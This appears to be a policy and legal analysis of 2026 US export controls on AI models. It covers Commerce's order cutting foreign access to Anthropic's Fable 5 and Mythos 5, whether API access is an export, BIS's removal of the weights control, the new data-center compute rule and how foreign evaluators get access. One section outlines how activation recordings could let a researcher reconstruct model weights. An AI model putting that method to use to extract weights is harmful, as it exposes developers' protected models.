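
In its own announcement, Anthropic said it had trained a new filter that blocked the reported bypass in more than 99 percent of cases but also stopped more harmless coding requests. It also promised the American government earlier access to important new models, a share of its computing power for testing and research, and quick notice of serious bypasses. It made no similar promises to foreign governments' institutes.

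Commerce reserved the right to reimpose the license requirement "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments". Spencer Fane notes that the letter does not define what would trigger reimposition and provides for no notice, hearing or appeal. A foreign laboratory planning a six-month study of Fable 5 therefore had to allow for losing access to the model partway through because of a dispute it had no part in.

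Foreign organizations did not immediately get access to Mythos 5 after the license requirement ended. When Anthropic announced the requirement's withdrawal, it was still coordinating with the government on extending the model to more American and international partners.

### Evaluators, foreign staff and other researchers

The UK's AI Security Institute is the best-documented foreign evaluator in the episode. A British minister told the House of Lords on June 16 that the institute was "one of only a handful of organisations" with access to both models before their release, according to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The Stack reported that the institute's staff had also found weaknesses in Fable 5's safeguards and discussed them publicly on June 9.

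The public record does not show whether the institute kept any access after June 12. It probably lost it, because Anthropic said it was removing access for all users. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, said that the most advanced AI had been "cut off for everyone in Britain". But he was speaking generally, and an evaluator may have a separate arrangement from ordinary customers. (In September Anthropic left the institute out of pre-release testing of a later model, Mythos 5.1, without publicly explaining why, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.)

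American government testing continued. CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards, and its researchers found them "extraordinarily strong", according to Anthropic. The British institute had just spent days looking for weaknesses in the old safeguards, so it was unusually well placed to check the new ones. If it had no access, the order removed one of the most useful independent checks on the problem the government wanted fixed.

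The European Commission had even less time with the models. Anthropic offered the EU access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation, and the EU lost it within days, according to Chatham House. The Commission said it was assessing the consequences. It is unclear what tests, if any, the Commission had begun.

Researchers who relied on ordinary customer access lost Fable 5 too. The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban* mentions government researchers and hospitals among the British users affected. Researchers comparing Fable 5 with other models could still analyze answers they had already collected, but could not repeat tests or follow up on surprising results. There is no public count of the studies that stopped, but few long projects can have depended on Fable 5 because it had been available for only three days. A similar order against a model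 that researchers had used for a year would do much more damage.

Anthropic's foreign employees lost access to Mythos 5 for two weeks and to Fable 5 for 18 days. The company had roughly 3,000 employees but has not published how many were foreign persons. Just Security cites an estimate that about 70 percent of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were foreign-born or foreign-educated. That figure cannot be used to estimate how many of Anthropic's staff lost access, because it includes green card holders and American citizens, whom the order did not affect.

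It is also unclear which parts of their work stopped. Anthropic described the order as covering "all access" by foreign nationals, which would include inspecting weights and testing safeguards internally as well as sending prompts. The company still trained and tested a new filter within the 18 days. It may have relied on American citizens and permanent residents until June 26, but it has not described how it divided the work.

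Even after the withdrawal, a company that gives foreign staff sensitive evaluation work still faces some legal risk. A Just Security article argues that a model's answers can themselves contain controlled technical information, so an employee who tests whether a model can help design a weapon might receive such information even if the model needs no license. The article recommends that AI companies adapt the technology control plans long used in other industries, with logs of prompts and answers and stricter vetting for people who can move weights or disable safeguards. According to the article, most employees would probably need only basic checks, but a Chinese citizen without a green card might have to stay out of certain weapons-related evaluations.

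## The legal dispute over whether access to a model is an export

Commerce withdrew its restrictions on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 before any court had decided whether it could impose them. Legion LegalTech, an American customer of Anthropic, sued the government in Washington, DC on June 23, 2026 and asked the judge to vacate the order (The Next Web, 2026). Legion employs developers who work from Canada, according to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*, so the order would have hurt it even if Anthropic had found a way to keep serving Americans. Legion claimed a "contractual right and license" to use Fable 5, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5 ban* (2026). It argued that the order went beyond the powers granted by ECRA and by the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the statute behind most American sanctions.

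Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access. Its law firm's account, Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, mentions no ruling. The dismissal set no precedent, and whether access to a model is an export is still unresolved in December 2026. Lutnick's letters are the main public statement of the government's view, and commentators have had to supply most of the reasoning for it.

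Legion also argued that no export classification covers access to hosted models, according to TechRadar. That is true but does little to help the company's case, because BIS can send a letter requiring a license for an item not on the control list. The harder questions for the government are whether the models are items under the EAR and whether letting someone use them counts as an export.

### Whether a model is technology or software

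Loveless's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* summarizes the government's case that export controls have always covered intangible technology and software, and that a frontier model is exactly the kind of dual-use capability they exist to govern. Few lawyers would dispute the first point. According to Tech Policy Press's *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent*, the aftermath of the 1990s encryption lawsuits settled that the government can control intangible code. The second is more of a policy argument. The EAR cover commodities, software and technology, so Commerce has to show that a capability comes in one of those forms.

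According to Mayer Brown, Commerce had previously claimed control over weights and source code but had never treated a whole AI model as controlled technology. The EAR's definition of technology includes the word "models", but the firm traces that wording to 1996 or earlier, long before it could have referred to AI models. The definition also requires that technology be necessary for developing, producing or using some item, and Lutnick named no such item in his first letter.

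The government could answer that the item is the running model, and that the weights are the information needed to produce a working copy. BIS took a similar view in January 2025, when it put 4E091 in the technology group of the control list. This reading is reasonable, and *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) supports it by calling weights the "cleanest fit" for export controls. But under this reading, the controlled technology is the weights, which Anthropic's customers never receive.

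If the government classified the model as software, it would not need to name another item. However, the deemed-export rule excludes object code, which a running model closely resembles, so the government would probably lose its power to restrict access by foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own engineers. It could still control sending the software abroad, but a hosted model stays on its server when people in other countries use it.

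### Whether answering a prompt releases the model

The June 26 letter, quoted by Semafor, removed the license requirement for certain exports of Mythos 5, "including deemed exports and reexports". This wording implies that Anthropic exports the model when it lets a foreign national use it. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) describes the order as targeting "mere usage" and calls this use of export law unprecedented.

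For users abroad, the government would have to show that Anthropic sent the model out of the country. Reddie describes what crosses the border as "access to capability rather than possession of technology". For foreign nationals in the United States, the government would have to show a release. Harvard Law Review points out that a user sends a prompt and receives an answer without seeing the model's weights, architecture or source code. It calls treating that exchange as a release "a considerable stretch" and concludes that without a release, Commerce had no authority over foreign nationals' access inside the country.

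BIS's cloud opinions, in which the bureau generally did not treat remote use of software as an export, support the same conclusion. They were still on the bureau's website in June 2026, according to Mayer Brown. The opinions don't prevent BIS from changing its position, and none of them concerned a program that can write new hacking tools on request. Still, companies had relied on them for more than a decade, and BIS had not withdrawn them when Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter based on the assumption that remote use is an export.

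Mayer Brown and Rozenshtein also cite as support the Remote Access Security Act, the pending bill to let BIS regulate remote use. If BIS already had this power, the House would have had little reason to pass the bill. This is fairly weak evidence, because legislators sometimes pass a bill to remove doubt, and a vote by one chamber in 2026 is a poor guide to what Congress meant in 2018. Chris McGuire, who worked on AI policy in the Biden White House, told Schneider (2026), in *Emergency Pod*, that there were "probably ways" to regulate API access under existing rules, but he had not seen the letter and did not explain how.

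Harvard Law Review predicts that Commerce will respond with an argument about distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Someone who sends a model a huge number of questions can use the replies to build an imitation. Anthropic has itself warned that foreign laboratories such as DeepSeek have extracted abilities from its models this way. The government could argue that access amounts to handing the model over if it lets a rival copy the model.

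The essay responds that BIS does not count "theoretical or potential access" as a release. It also compares distillation with reverse engineering. A skilled programmer can reconstruct something like the original source code from object code, though the work is slow and difficult. If that possibility doesn't bring object code under the deemed-export rule, the essay argues, the possibility of distillation should not make a model's answer a release of the model.

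The comparison to object code is persuasive for users inside the United States. It is less useful for users abroad, because emailing object code to another country is an ordinary export of software. For them, the better argument is that they never receive any program.

Distillation also produces a different model, with new weights that need not resemble the original ones, and the imitator may never learn how the original works. BIS knew about distillation in January 2025, when it required developers to count some of the computing used to produce training data that came from other closed models. Yet the same rule placed no new restrictions on API access. The government would have to explain why a risk it had handled by controlling the imitator's weights now made every prompt an export.

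Even if a court accepted the argument that users can copy a model from its answers, it would apply to only some users. Copying a model takes a very large number of answers and an intention to train on them. A license requirement for bulk querying, or for customers who refuse to say what they are building, would address that concern. A British evaluator who sends a few thousand test prompts is not copying the model in any useful sense, but the June order barred foreign nationals from sending even one.

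### Single answers as controlled technology

Rozenshtein suggests another theory that avoids most of these difficulties. The EAR already control some equipment and software for conducting cyberattacks. If a model's answer contains information necessary to develop or use such an item, the answer itself may be controlled technology. The user plainly receives the answer, so this theory doesn't depend on whether the user also received the model.

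BIS's 2014 opinion on hosted software gives this theory some support, because BIS warned there that technology might be exported even when the software was not. An AI developer is also in a weaker position than the cloud company BIS cleared in 2009, because that company only rented out machines, while the developer's own model generates the answers.

Harvard Law Review objects that Lutnick imposed the license requirement on the two models by name, without mentioning outputs or saying which controlled items they might help someone build. It also objects that the dangerous answers don't exist yet when a user opens an account, so the user has at most potential access to them. Mayer Brown is more willing to read the letter as aimed at what the models can produce in an attack. On that narrower reading, BIS would not be claiming power over AI models in general.

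The theory is sound for particular answers. If a model gave a foreign national unpublished, working instructions for a controlled hacking tool, it would be odd to call the instructions harmless because a machine wrote them. But most answers have nothing to do with controlled items, and many repeat published information, which is outside the EAR. As Rozenshtein explains, a ban on all access would therefore have to be justified as prevention, on the grounds that the model's safeguards are so unreliable that only blocking everyone will stop the dangerous answers. Anthropic and the government disagreed about whether the safeguards were that unreliable.

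Safety evaluators face more legal risk under this theory than ordinary users. A historian who uses a model to summarize letters is unlikely ever to receive controlled technology, but an evaluator who tests whether a model can write attack software is trying to obtain it, and receives it whenever the model writes the software.

### Whether the two powers reach every foreign person

Even if a court accepted that access is an export, Commerce would still need authority to require a license from everyone. For that authority, Lutnick cited ECRA's provision on emerging technologies and the EAR's rule on military intelligence.

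The statute clearly allows letters of this general kind. Section 4817(b)(1), in the text published by FindLaw, lets Commerce set interim controls, for instance by notifying one exporter that it needs a license. But this power covers only technology "identified pursuant to subsection (a)", and that identification process must include a notice and comment period, in which the public can respond to a proposal.

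Anthropic released the models on June 9 and received the letter on June 12, so Commerce cannot have held a comment period on them in between. It would have to show that an earlier, broader identification covered them. In the June 18 letter that the Office of Rep. Liccardo published, four House members asked whether Commerce had followed the required process and, if not, what allowed it to skip it. (They cited section 4817(b)(2), which concerns levels of control, rather than subsection (a).)

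Congress allowed interim controls on technology that the government has already identified, but it did not provide for interim identification. The government could argue that interim controls are meant for emergencies and would be useless if BIS had to wait for public comments. This argument has some force as policy but doesn't fit the text well. Unless Commerce can point to an earlier identification, the interim-control power is probably the weaker of the two.

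The military-intelligence rule requires no such process and applies to any item subject to the EAR. BIS's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses* requires an exporter to get a license if it knows that an item is intended for military-intelligence use in Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia or Venezuela. BIS created the restriction in a 2021 rule, *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls*. Lutnick relied on a second paragraph, about the risk of diversion to such users.

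Commerce can reasonably say that diversion may begin anywhere, since a Chinese intelligence officer could work through a front company in Canada or borrow an account in Seoul. The June 26 letter shows that officials considered this risk, since Axios reports that Commerce had evaluated "diversion risks" before clearing the organizations on its list. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave Commerce a factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence, but it knows of no precedent for a worldwide requirement that covers every foreign person regardless of use.

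Brian Egan made a similar point before the letter became public, in Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. Commerce had fairly regularly used is-informed letters to restrict chip exports to particular Chinese buyers. Egan saw nothing new in the use of such letters, but called the breadth of this order unprecedented. McGuire recalled that the Biden administration had generally exempted its emerging-technology controls from the deemed-export rules because it worried about the effect on American business.

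An unprecedented order can still be lawful, and judges are often reluctant to second-guess the government about intelligence risks. But the rule requires a risk of diversion to particular users in particular countries. That risk is easier to show for weights, because a single stolen copy gives a foreign agency permanent use of the model, than for API access, which the developer can monitor and cut off. It is very hard to show for a British government institute that had tested the same models before their release. A court could uphold the order for some recipients and still find that Commerce had no basis for including that institute.

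Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could instead put models in 0Y521, a holding category on the control list, with technical thresholds that apply to every developer. This would be fairer than singling out one company, and other developers would know whether the controls applied to them. But it would not settle what counts as an export. The existing entry, 4E091, covered only weights, so BIS could not have used it to stop anyone from sending a prompt either.

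IEEPA covers more kinds of dealings with foreigners than export law does, and the Treasury Department has already used its sanctions powers to restrict some cloud services to Russia. But Harvard Law Review argues that IEEPA would be an even weaker basis for controlling access to models. The statute bars the government from controlling "informational materials", which arguably include a model's answers. The Treasury also has no direct equivalent of an is-informed letter. An existing emergency order on information technology concerns foreign adversaries and was designed for imports. Commerce can't simply adopt the Treasury's view of cloud services, because its own powers come from a different statute.

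### Published material and free speech

Section 734.7 excludes published technology and software from the EAR. Harvard Law Review calls this a "plausible out" for Anthropic because so many people could use Fable 5. The argument is doubtful for the model itself, because customers never had Fable's weights and could not pass them on. Mythos 5 was even further from being published, since only approved organizations could use it.

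Still, the exclusion creates a problem for the government. If letting someone use Fable 5 releases the model to that person, then Anthropic had already released it to hundreds of millions of people before the letter arrived. Commerce could reply that Anthropic's terms of service restricted what users did with the model. But it would then be arguing that users received enough of the model to count as an export but not enough to count as publication. The simpler view is that users received neither the model nor its weights.

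Legion's complaint invoked IEEPA's ban on controlling informational materials, and a Harvard Law Review essay considers that argument at least plausible for Fable and its outputs. But Lutnick relied on ECRA, so the ban doesn't obviously limit an export order, though Legion could use it to block a switch to sanctions law. The essay suggests that the ban and the exclusion for published material both reflect the First Amendment's protection of access to information, so a plaintiff might do better to rely on the Constitution.

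A free-speech claim would be strongest for the model's answers, which are mostly text that people want to read. The government would reply that it was restricting a dangerous tool, regardless of any opinions in the answers. That argument is fairly convincing for working attack code, but much less so for answers to a French scholar's questions about medieval law, which the order also covered. An American customer or developer would be better placed to bring the claim than a foreign institute, whose constitutional rights outside the United States are uncertain at best.

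The nearest parallel is a long dispute over files for 3D-printed guns. Defense Distributed put such files online in 2013, and the State Department promptly told it to take them down under the export rules for weapons, according to Duke Center for Firearms Law's *Litigation Highlight State of Washington v. United States Department of State* (2019). Defense Distributed sued over the government's power to regulate their publication. A gun file is more like a model's weights than like API access, because anyone who downloads it has a complete copy.

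In May 2021, the plaintiffs in a case related to that dispute asked a Texas court for a preliminary injunction, and the court held a hearing. Before it could rule, the government argued that the claims were moot because the State Department no longer regulated the files, according to the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas in *Defense Distributed et al v. United States Department of State et al* (2023). Commerce can likewise end a restriction with a letter. It withdrew the Anthropic order a week after Legion sued, when there was little left for a court to vacate. A future challenge might also end without a ruling unless the order lasts for months or the plaintiff can show that another is likely.

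### The five levels of access

The government's legal argument gets stronger as the researcher receives more of the model. The table ranks the five levels of access by how easily Commerce could show that each is an export when the researcher is a foreign person.

| Access | What the researcher receives | Case for calling it an export |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts through an API | Answers | Weak, except for answers that contain controlled technology |
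| Fine-tuning through an interface | Answers from an altered copy | Weak, but controlled answers are more likely |
| Reading internal activity | Processed results or raw activations | Weak for most results, strong for recordings that reveal weights |
| Inspecting weights on site | A view of the weights | Strong |
| Holding a copy | The weights | Strongest |

Commentators mostly agree on the weakest and strongest cases for calling access an export. The weakest is API access, because the user receives none of the weights. The strongest is sending a copy to a researcher in London, which is plainly an export whether the weights are technology or software. Harvard Law Review considers a release probable when a foreign researcher inspects weights at a terminal in California. The researcher's best counterargument would be that weights resemble object code, but BIS weakened that argument in January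 2025 by listing weights as technology.

Serious audits often require fine-tuning a model or observing its internal activity, and the commentary on the June order barely covers either. Fine-tuning is legally close to API access. The researcher sends examples to the developer, which changes the weights on its own machines and returns only the model's answers, so the researcher never sees the weights. This is no longer true if the developer also hands over the altered model or a file listing the changes to its weights, because the researcher then holds weights of some kind.

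The main legal risk in fine-tuning a model comes from the answers it then gives. Evaluators sometimes train a copy to stop refusing requests, to measure what the model could do without its safeguards. Such a copy is more likely to write out a working attack, the kind of output Rozenshtein's theory would cover. The government could also justify a preventive ban more easily, because it could not rely on safeguards that the evaluator had removed.

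Reading a model's internal activity is harder to classify because it covers quite different practices. A researcher might ask the developer's system to test whether the model represents certain statements as true, and receive one score for each statement. Another might alter activations partway through and read the resulting answer. Both practices are close to API access because they reveal little about individual weights. But a researcher who takes away complete recordings of the numbers entering and leaving each layer may have taken much of the model.

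A researcher could solve for a layer's weights with relatively few recordings. If the layer's inputs are lists of 10,000 numbers, the researcher would need 10,000 independent inputs, and a language model generates one input for every token it processes. Somewhat more than 10,000 tokens of varied text, or roughly 7,500 English words, might therefore be enough. The same text passes through every layer, so one set of recordings could expose many tables of weights at once. The researcher would need both the inputs and the outputs of each multiplication, and rounding would introduce errors. But the result would closely approximate the actual weights, whereas distillation produces only a model that imitates the original.

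The developer could argue that recordings give only potential access to the weights until someone does the calculation. This argument is weaker here than for API users, because solving these equations is routine, whereas reverse engineering a program takes skill and may fail. A court that regards weights as technology would probably find that a complete set of recordings reveals them. The case for a release is much weaker if the recordings stay on the developer's machines or cover only one side of each multiplication. Even partial recordings can disclose the number and widths of a model's layers, which a developer may also keep secret and which BIS could regard as technology in their own right.

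Without an enforced control list entry, even exports of weights would usually need no license. Whether access counts as an export therefore matters mainly when BIS imposes a license requirement by letter, which it can do only for exports, reexports and transfers. A developer that gives foreign researchers only API access could challenge such a letter by arguing that API access is not an export. If the researchers held copies of the weights, the developer would have to argue instead that Commerce lacked the power to restrict those particular recipients.

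## November 2026: the weights control is removed and remote computing is restricted

On November 19, 2026, 18 months after announcing that it would not enforce 4E091, BIS removed the entry from the control list. It did so in an interim final rule, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which is mostly about chips. The same rule created a license requirement aimed at data centers abroad that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. (BIS now writes "SI", for super intelligence, where it used to write "AI", because of a presidential order on terminology.)

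### What BIS removed and what it kept

BIS rescinded the worldwide license requirement of January 2025 and most of the rest of the AI Diffusion Rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's analysis, lists 4E091 and several license exceptions among the deletions. The provision on models trained abroad with American chips applied only to 4E091 weights, so it no longer applies to anything.

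According to Morrison Foerster, two parts of the old regime survived: a license exception for chip manufacturing, and the worldwide scope of the rule that extends American export law to advanced chips made abroad with American technology. Neither restricts the transfer of weights.

In the new rule's summary, BIS explains the removal only by saying that it formalizes the May 2025 announcement and that the Diffusion Rule "has never been enforced". The lack of enforcement is a weak reason, since BIS chose not to enforce the rule. The summary gives no reason for dropping the control on weights in particular, and the press release (BIS, 2026) does not mention weights. As in May 2025, BIS did not answer its earlier argument about leaked copies.

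BIS had promised in May 2025 to replace the Diffusion Rule. The new chip controls partly replace it, but no new control on weights appears in the summary, the press release or Morrison Foerster's list of the main changes. The press release describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, so it may not be up to BIS whether a control on weights returns.

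### The present classification of closed weights

The control list no longer has an entry for model weights. If unpublished weights are technology, a general-purpose model's weights are most plausibly classified as EAR99 again, and a developer can send them to most recipients without a license. The university in Zurich that would have faced a presumption of denial under the 2025 rule could now receive a copy, and the visiting professor from India could open the weight files in California. Embargoes, the Entity List and the controls on weapons and military-intelligence uses still apply.

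BIS deleted 4E091 without saying whether it still regards weights as technology, so some doubt remains about their status. A developer needs no license either way for an ordinary transfer to a French or Brazilian university. The question matters if BIS sends an is-informed letter, because BIS can require a license only for items subject to the EAR.

Specialized models are harder to classify. Many entries on the control list cover technology "required" to develop a listed item. The EAR limit this to technology peculiarly responsible for the item's controlled features. A general language model does not fit that description well, but a small model trained on confidential design data for one kind of military-grade sensor might. Its owner should check the entry for the sensor before sending the weights abroad.

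The deletion also does not clearly protect anyone who sent covered weights abroad without a license before November 19. Repealing a regulation does not ordinarily excuse earlier violations, so there is still a small risk that a later administration will bring a case.

BIS can also restrict weights through the conditions it attaches to chip exports. According to the law firm Fenwick, a January 2026 policy on selling certain chips to China requires the exporter to verify that the recipient will not transfer weights trained on those chips to end users not disclosed to BIS. This condition could affect a foreign scholar who asks a Chinese developer for a copy of such a model, even though the weights have no export-control entry of their own.

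Other federal policy may matter more than the control list. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) describes an administration framework for AI models that the government had not published by mid-October. It was unclear which models the framework covered and whether it stopped developers from sharing them with foreign governments. Even if a British institute needed no export license for a model's weights, the developer might therefore have agreed not to provide them.

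### The new requirement for data centers

BIS already required a license to send advanced AI chips to a company headquartered in China, wherever the company wanted to install them, and had repeated this in guidance dated May 31 (BIS, 2026). The new section 744.24 is meant to stop such companies from renting the chips abroad instead.

A supplier now needs a license to export, reexport or transfer advanced AI chips if it knows they are for a data center that will provide more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP) to certain customers. These are customers that are headquartered, or have an ultimate parent company headquartered, in Macau or Country Group D:5, the arms-embargoed countries that include China. "Knowledge" under the EAR includes awareness of a high probability, so a supplier can't avoid the requirement by not asking. BIS will review applications case by case.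 It exempted commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops use to suggest products.

The restriction depends on where a data center's customers have their headquarters, so it can apply to a data center in Paris or Dubai. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) incorrectly describes it as applying to data centers in embargoed countries.

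The requirement also applies after the original sale. If a data center imports chips for European customers and later rents enough of them to a Chinese company, whoever makes that change needs a license. Morrison Foerster says the usual allowance for small amounts of American content does not apply, so an operator cannot avoid the rule by buying foreign-made servers that contain covered chips. The threshold can also apply to several data centers combined if they are networked to share work as a single system.

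### What 12,000,000 units amounts to

BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) introduced TPP as a measure of a chip's theoretical top speed. The calculation for one chip has three steps:

1. Take the number of multiply-and-add steps the chip can perform per second, in trillions.
2. Double it, because manufacturers count each step as two operations.
3. Multiply by the length in bits of the numbers the chip is working with. If the chip handles several lengths, use the one that gives the highest result.

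Nvidia's H200, a common AI chip, performs about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800. On 16-bit numbers it runs at half the speed, which gives the same TPP. The table uses Nvidia's published speeds for three of its chips.

| Chip | TPP of one chip | Chips needed to exceed 12,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| A100 (2020) | about 5,000 | about 2,400 |
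| H200 (2024) | about 15,800 | about 760 |
| B200 (2024) | about 36,000 | about 330 |

BIS's January 2026 policy on sales to China, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), covers chips with a TPP below 21,000, including the H200. Even with the fastest chips the policy covers, a data center would need at least 572 of them to exceed the threshold.

TPP measures speed, so renting 760 H200s for an afternoon gives a customer the same TPP as renting them for a year. The threshold corresponds to 7.5 × 10^17 operations per second on 16-bit numbers. Training runs usually achieve well under this theoretical maximum. At 40 percent of it, a customer at the threshold would need more than ten years to reach 10^26 operations, the old threshold of 4E091, but about four months to match the computing used to train DeepSeek's V3. The rule therefore makes it hard to train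 the largest models on rented chips, but not smaller models that are still useful.

It does even less to stop people running a model that already exists. The main constraint on running a model is memory, because the chips have to hold all the weights at once. GPT-3's 175 billion parameters, at two bytes each, take up 350 gigabytes. An H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory, so three can hold the model and a fourth leaves room for the calculations. Four H200s have about 0.5% of the threshold TPP.

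A model with a trillion parameters needs 2,000 gigabytes of memory, or 15 H200 chips. A researcher would probably rent 16, in two standard servers, or about 2 percent of the threshold. Retraining every weight takes much more memory, because a common method stores about 16 bytes for each parameter. That would require at least 114 H200s, or 15 percent of the threshold. A scholar who wants to study one archived model is therefore very unlikely to reach the threshold.

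Section 744.24 is not a substitute for 4E091. By these figures, a company that obtained the weights of a trillion-parameter model could run about 47 copies, at 16 chips each, before reaching the threshold.

### Universities as customers

The safer reading of the rule is that it covers universities as well as companies. BIS's summary refers to "companies" headquartered in the listed countries, but its fuller description of section 744.24 refers to "an entity", which includes a Chinese university. BIS also had no obvious reason to let universities rent remote computing that companies can't rent, especially as some Chinese universities do military research.

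A university in Britain, India or Switzerland is not a covered customer, even if some of its students are Chinese citizens, because the test depends on where the university is headquartered, not on its students' nationality. A Chinese university's campus in Malaysia would probably count, although the phrase "ultimate parent company" fits a university awkwardly.

A small research project could still be affected by other customers' use. Morrison Foerster describes the threshold as an aggregate for a data center or a linked group of them. If that total includes all covered customers, a Beijing laboratory renting 16 chips could share the allowance with a large Chinese technology company. An operator close to the limit might refuse both, or stop accepting Chinese customers to avoid tracking the total. Morrison Foerster names the threshold and how use is added up as key points for industry to raise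 with BIS.

Researchers in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil may have a more immediate problem. The rule requires a license to send advanced AI chips to these countries, which BIS considers to have a higher risk of diversion. The 12,000,000 threshold does not apply to this requirement. A university in São Paulo could now receive an American model's weights without a license, but its supplier would generally need one to send the server to run them on. BIS exempted chips going to American-headquartered companies in these countries, subject to reporting, so the university could instead rent computing power from an American company's local data center.

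### Remote use is still not an export under this rule

Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* concludes that the new rule "materially narrows" the position in BIS's old cloud opinions without entirely overturning it. BIS did this by regulating the chips that provide the service.

BIS would require an operator in Dubai that has lawfully imported 2,000 H200s to get a license before renting 800 of them to a company in Shenzhen. It treats the new use of the chips as a transfer, even though nothing is exported when the company logs in or the operator sends back the results. BIS also expects data centers to investigate who owns their customers, a much heavier duty than its 2009 opinion implied.

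The license requirement applies to exports, reexports and transfers within a foreign country, so it appears not to affect chips that stay in the United States. BIS refers to data centers "wherever located", but selling a chip to a data center in Virginia is not an export. Section 744.24 would therefore seem not to apply to an American archive that ran old models on its own machines in Virginia for scholars in China.

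The rule is less clear about a data center abroad that runs a model and sells API access to it. BIS wrote of "direct or indirect access" to computing power and said it was concerned about running models as well as training them. A Chinese company that sent enough prompts to keep hundreds of chips busy might count as a covered customer. Even then, the license would be for the chips, and sending prompts to the model would not count as exporting it.

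This rule does little to support the government's June 2026 position that letting a foreigner use Fable 5 was an export. If BIS believed that remote use was already an export, it could have required a license for the rental itself. Government lawyers could fairly answer that an agency may choose a narrow measure without giving up a broader claim, and that renting a chip is different from using a model. But they would still have no published rule that supports the June position.

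### Deadlines and objections

The rule took effect on publication, without the usual public comment period beforehand. Johnson reports that Commerce relied on ECRA to skip that step. BIS is accepting comments until January 19, 2027, and could revise the rule afterwards.

Data centers that were already providing computing power above the threshold to covered customers have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license to continue. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions". The government can take just as long to decide an application, so an operator that spends December working out who owns its customers may not have an answer by the deadline.

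Morrison Foerster also objects that the rule makes "significant but contestable" assertions about the legal status of earlier data center projects that served Chinese companies remotely. Operators had relied on the cloud opinions when they set up such projects, and BIS had said in its May guidance that bona fide data centers otherwise following the EAR did not have to stop operating. If BIS now treats some of that business as unlawful, companies have less reason to trust its informal guidance on any subject, including model weights.

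Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) questions the choice of the five countries, the cost of compliance and BIS's capacity to enforce the rule. In *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (2026), the investment writer Gayed calls the exemption for American companies a "carve-out" for the largest cloud providers. In the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), the committee's Republican chairman, John Moolenaar, welcomes the rule as an important step in keeping chips out of "ill-intentioned hands".

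The doubts about enforcement are the most serious of these. BIS depends on operators to find out who ultimately owns their customers, and a Chinese company can rent through a front company or spread its work over several unconnected data centers. A university that applies under its own name is much easier to identify and turn away.

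## December 2026: how foreign evaluators and scholars get access

With 4E091 gone, a foreign researcher who wants to examine an American closed-weight model usually needs the developer's consent but no export license. The developer decides who gets access, what they can examine and how much of the evidence they can publish. In late 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI gave a few outside evaluators much deeper access than ordinary customers get, but most of those evaluators are American organizations.

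### Government institutes

Developers voluntarily let Britain's AI Security Institute test their models before release. According to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026), AI minister Kanishka Narayan defended this system in August but did not rule out legislation.

A few weeks later Anthropic left the institute out of pre-release testing of Mythos 5.1, though it reportedly gave similar American organizations access. ITPro reports that this was the first time the institute had missed an Anthropic model, and that it had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the week before. British officials saw signs of a "wider protectionist shift". It is unclear whether the American government had any part in the decision. In a letter to a parliamentary committee, White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, said the company and the institute still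 work together.

The British government discloses little about which models the institute tests or how. In January 2026 Narayan was asked in Parliament whether the institute had received the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta before release, as it had Google's Gemini 3. Narayan replied that the government does not give a "running commentary", according to Hansard. It is therefore unclear whether the institute ever inspects weights or only sends prompts to versions with weaker safeguards.

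In its job advertisements, the institute has required a baseline check, which covers identity and criminal record, and has preferred candidates who could pass a stricter counter-terrorism check. It has also encouraged people who do not meet the civil service's usual nationality rules to apply, so some of its evaluators may be citizens of third countries. If the institute showed them an American model's weights, the rules on deemed reexports would apply. That would rarely require a license at present, but a new American order could change this immediately.

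Other governments' institutes have less of a record of testing closed models. The American, British and Singaporean institutes used an open-weight model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, for a joint test in 2024. Anthropic signed a memorandum of cooperation with Japan's AI Safety Institute in October 2025, but such a memorandum does not oblige a company to provide any particular model.

### Evaluators working inside Anthropic and OpenAI

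In October 2026 Anthropic began giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a Californian nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the consulting company Accenture as evaluators and mentions early talks with the AI company Hugging Face.

METR, an American organization, has six people at Anthropic, with company laptops and office space. Their access to internal tools and systems roughly matches that of Anthropic's own risk-assessment team, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026). Anthropic pays METR no fee, and METR accepts no donations from AI companies or their employees. Its funders include the UK government's AI Security Institute, which is not known to have as much access to Anthropic as METR does.

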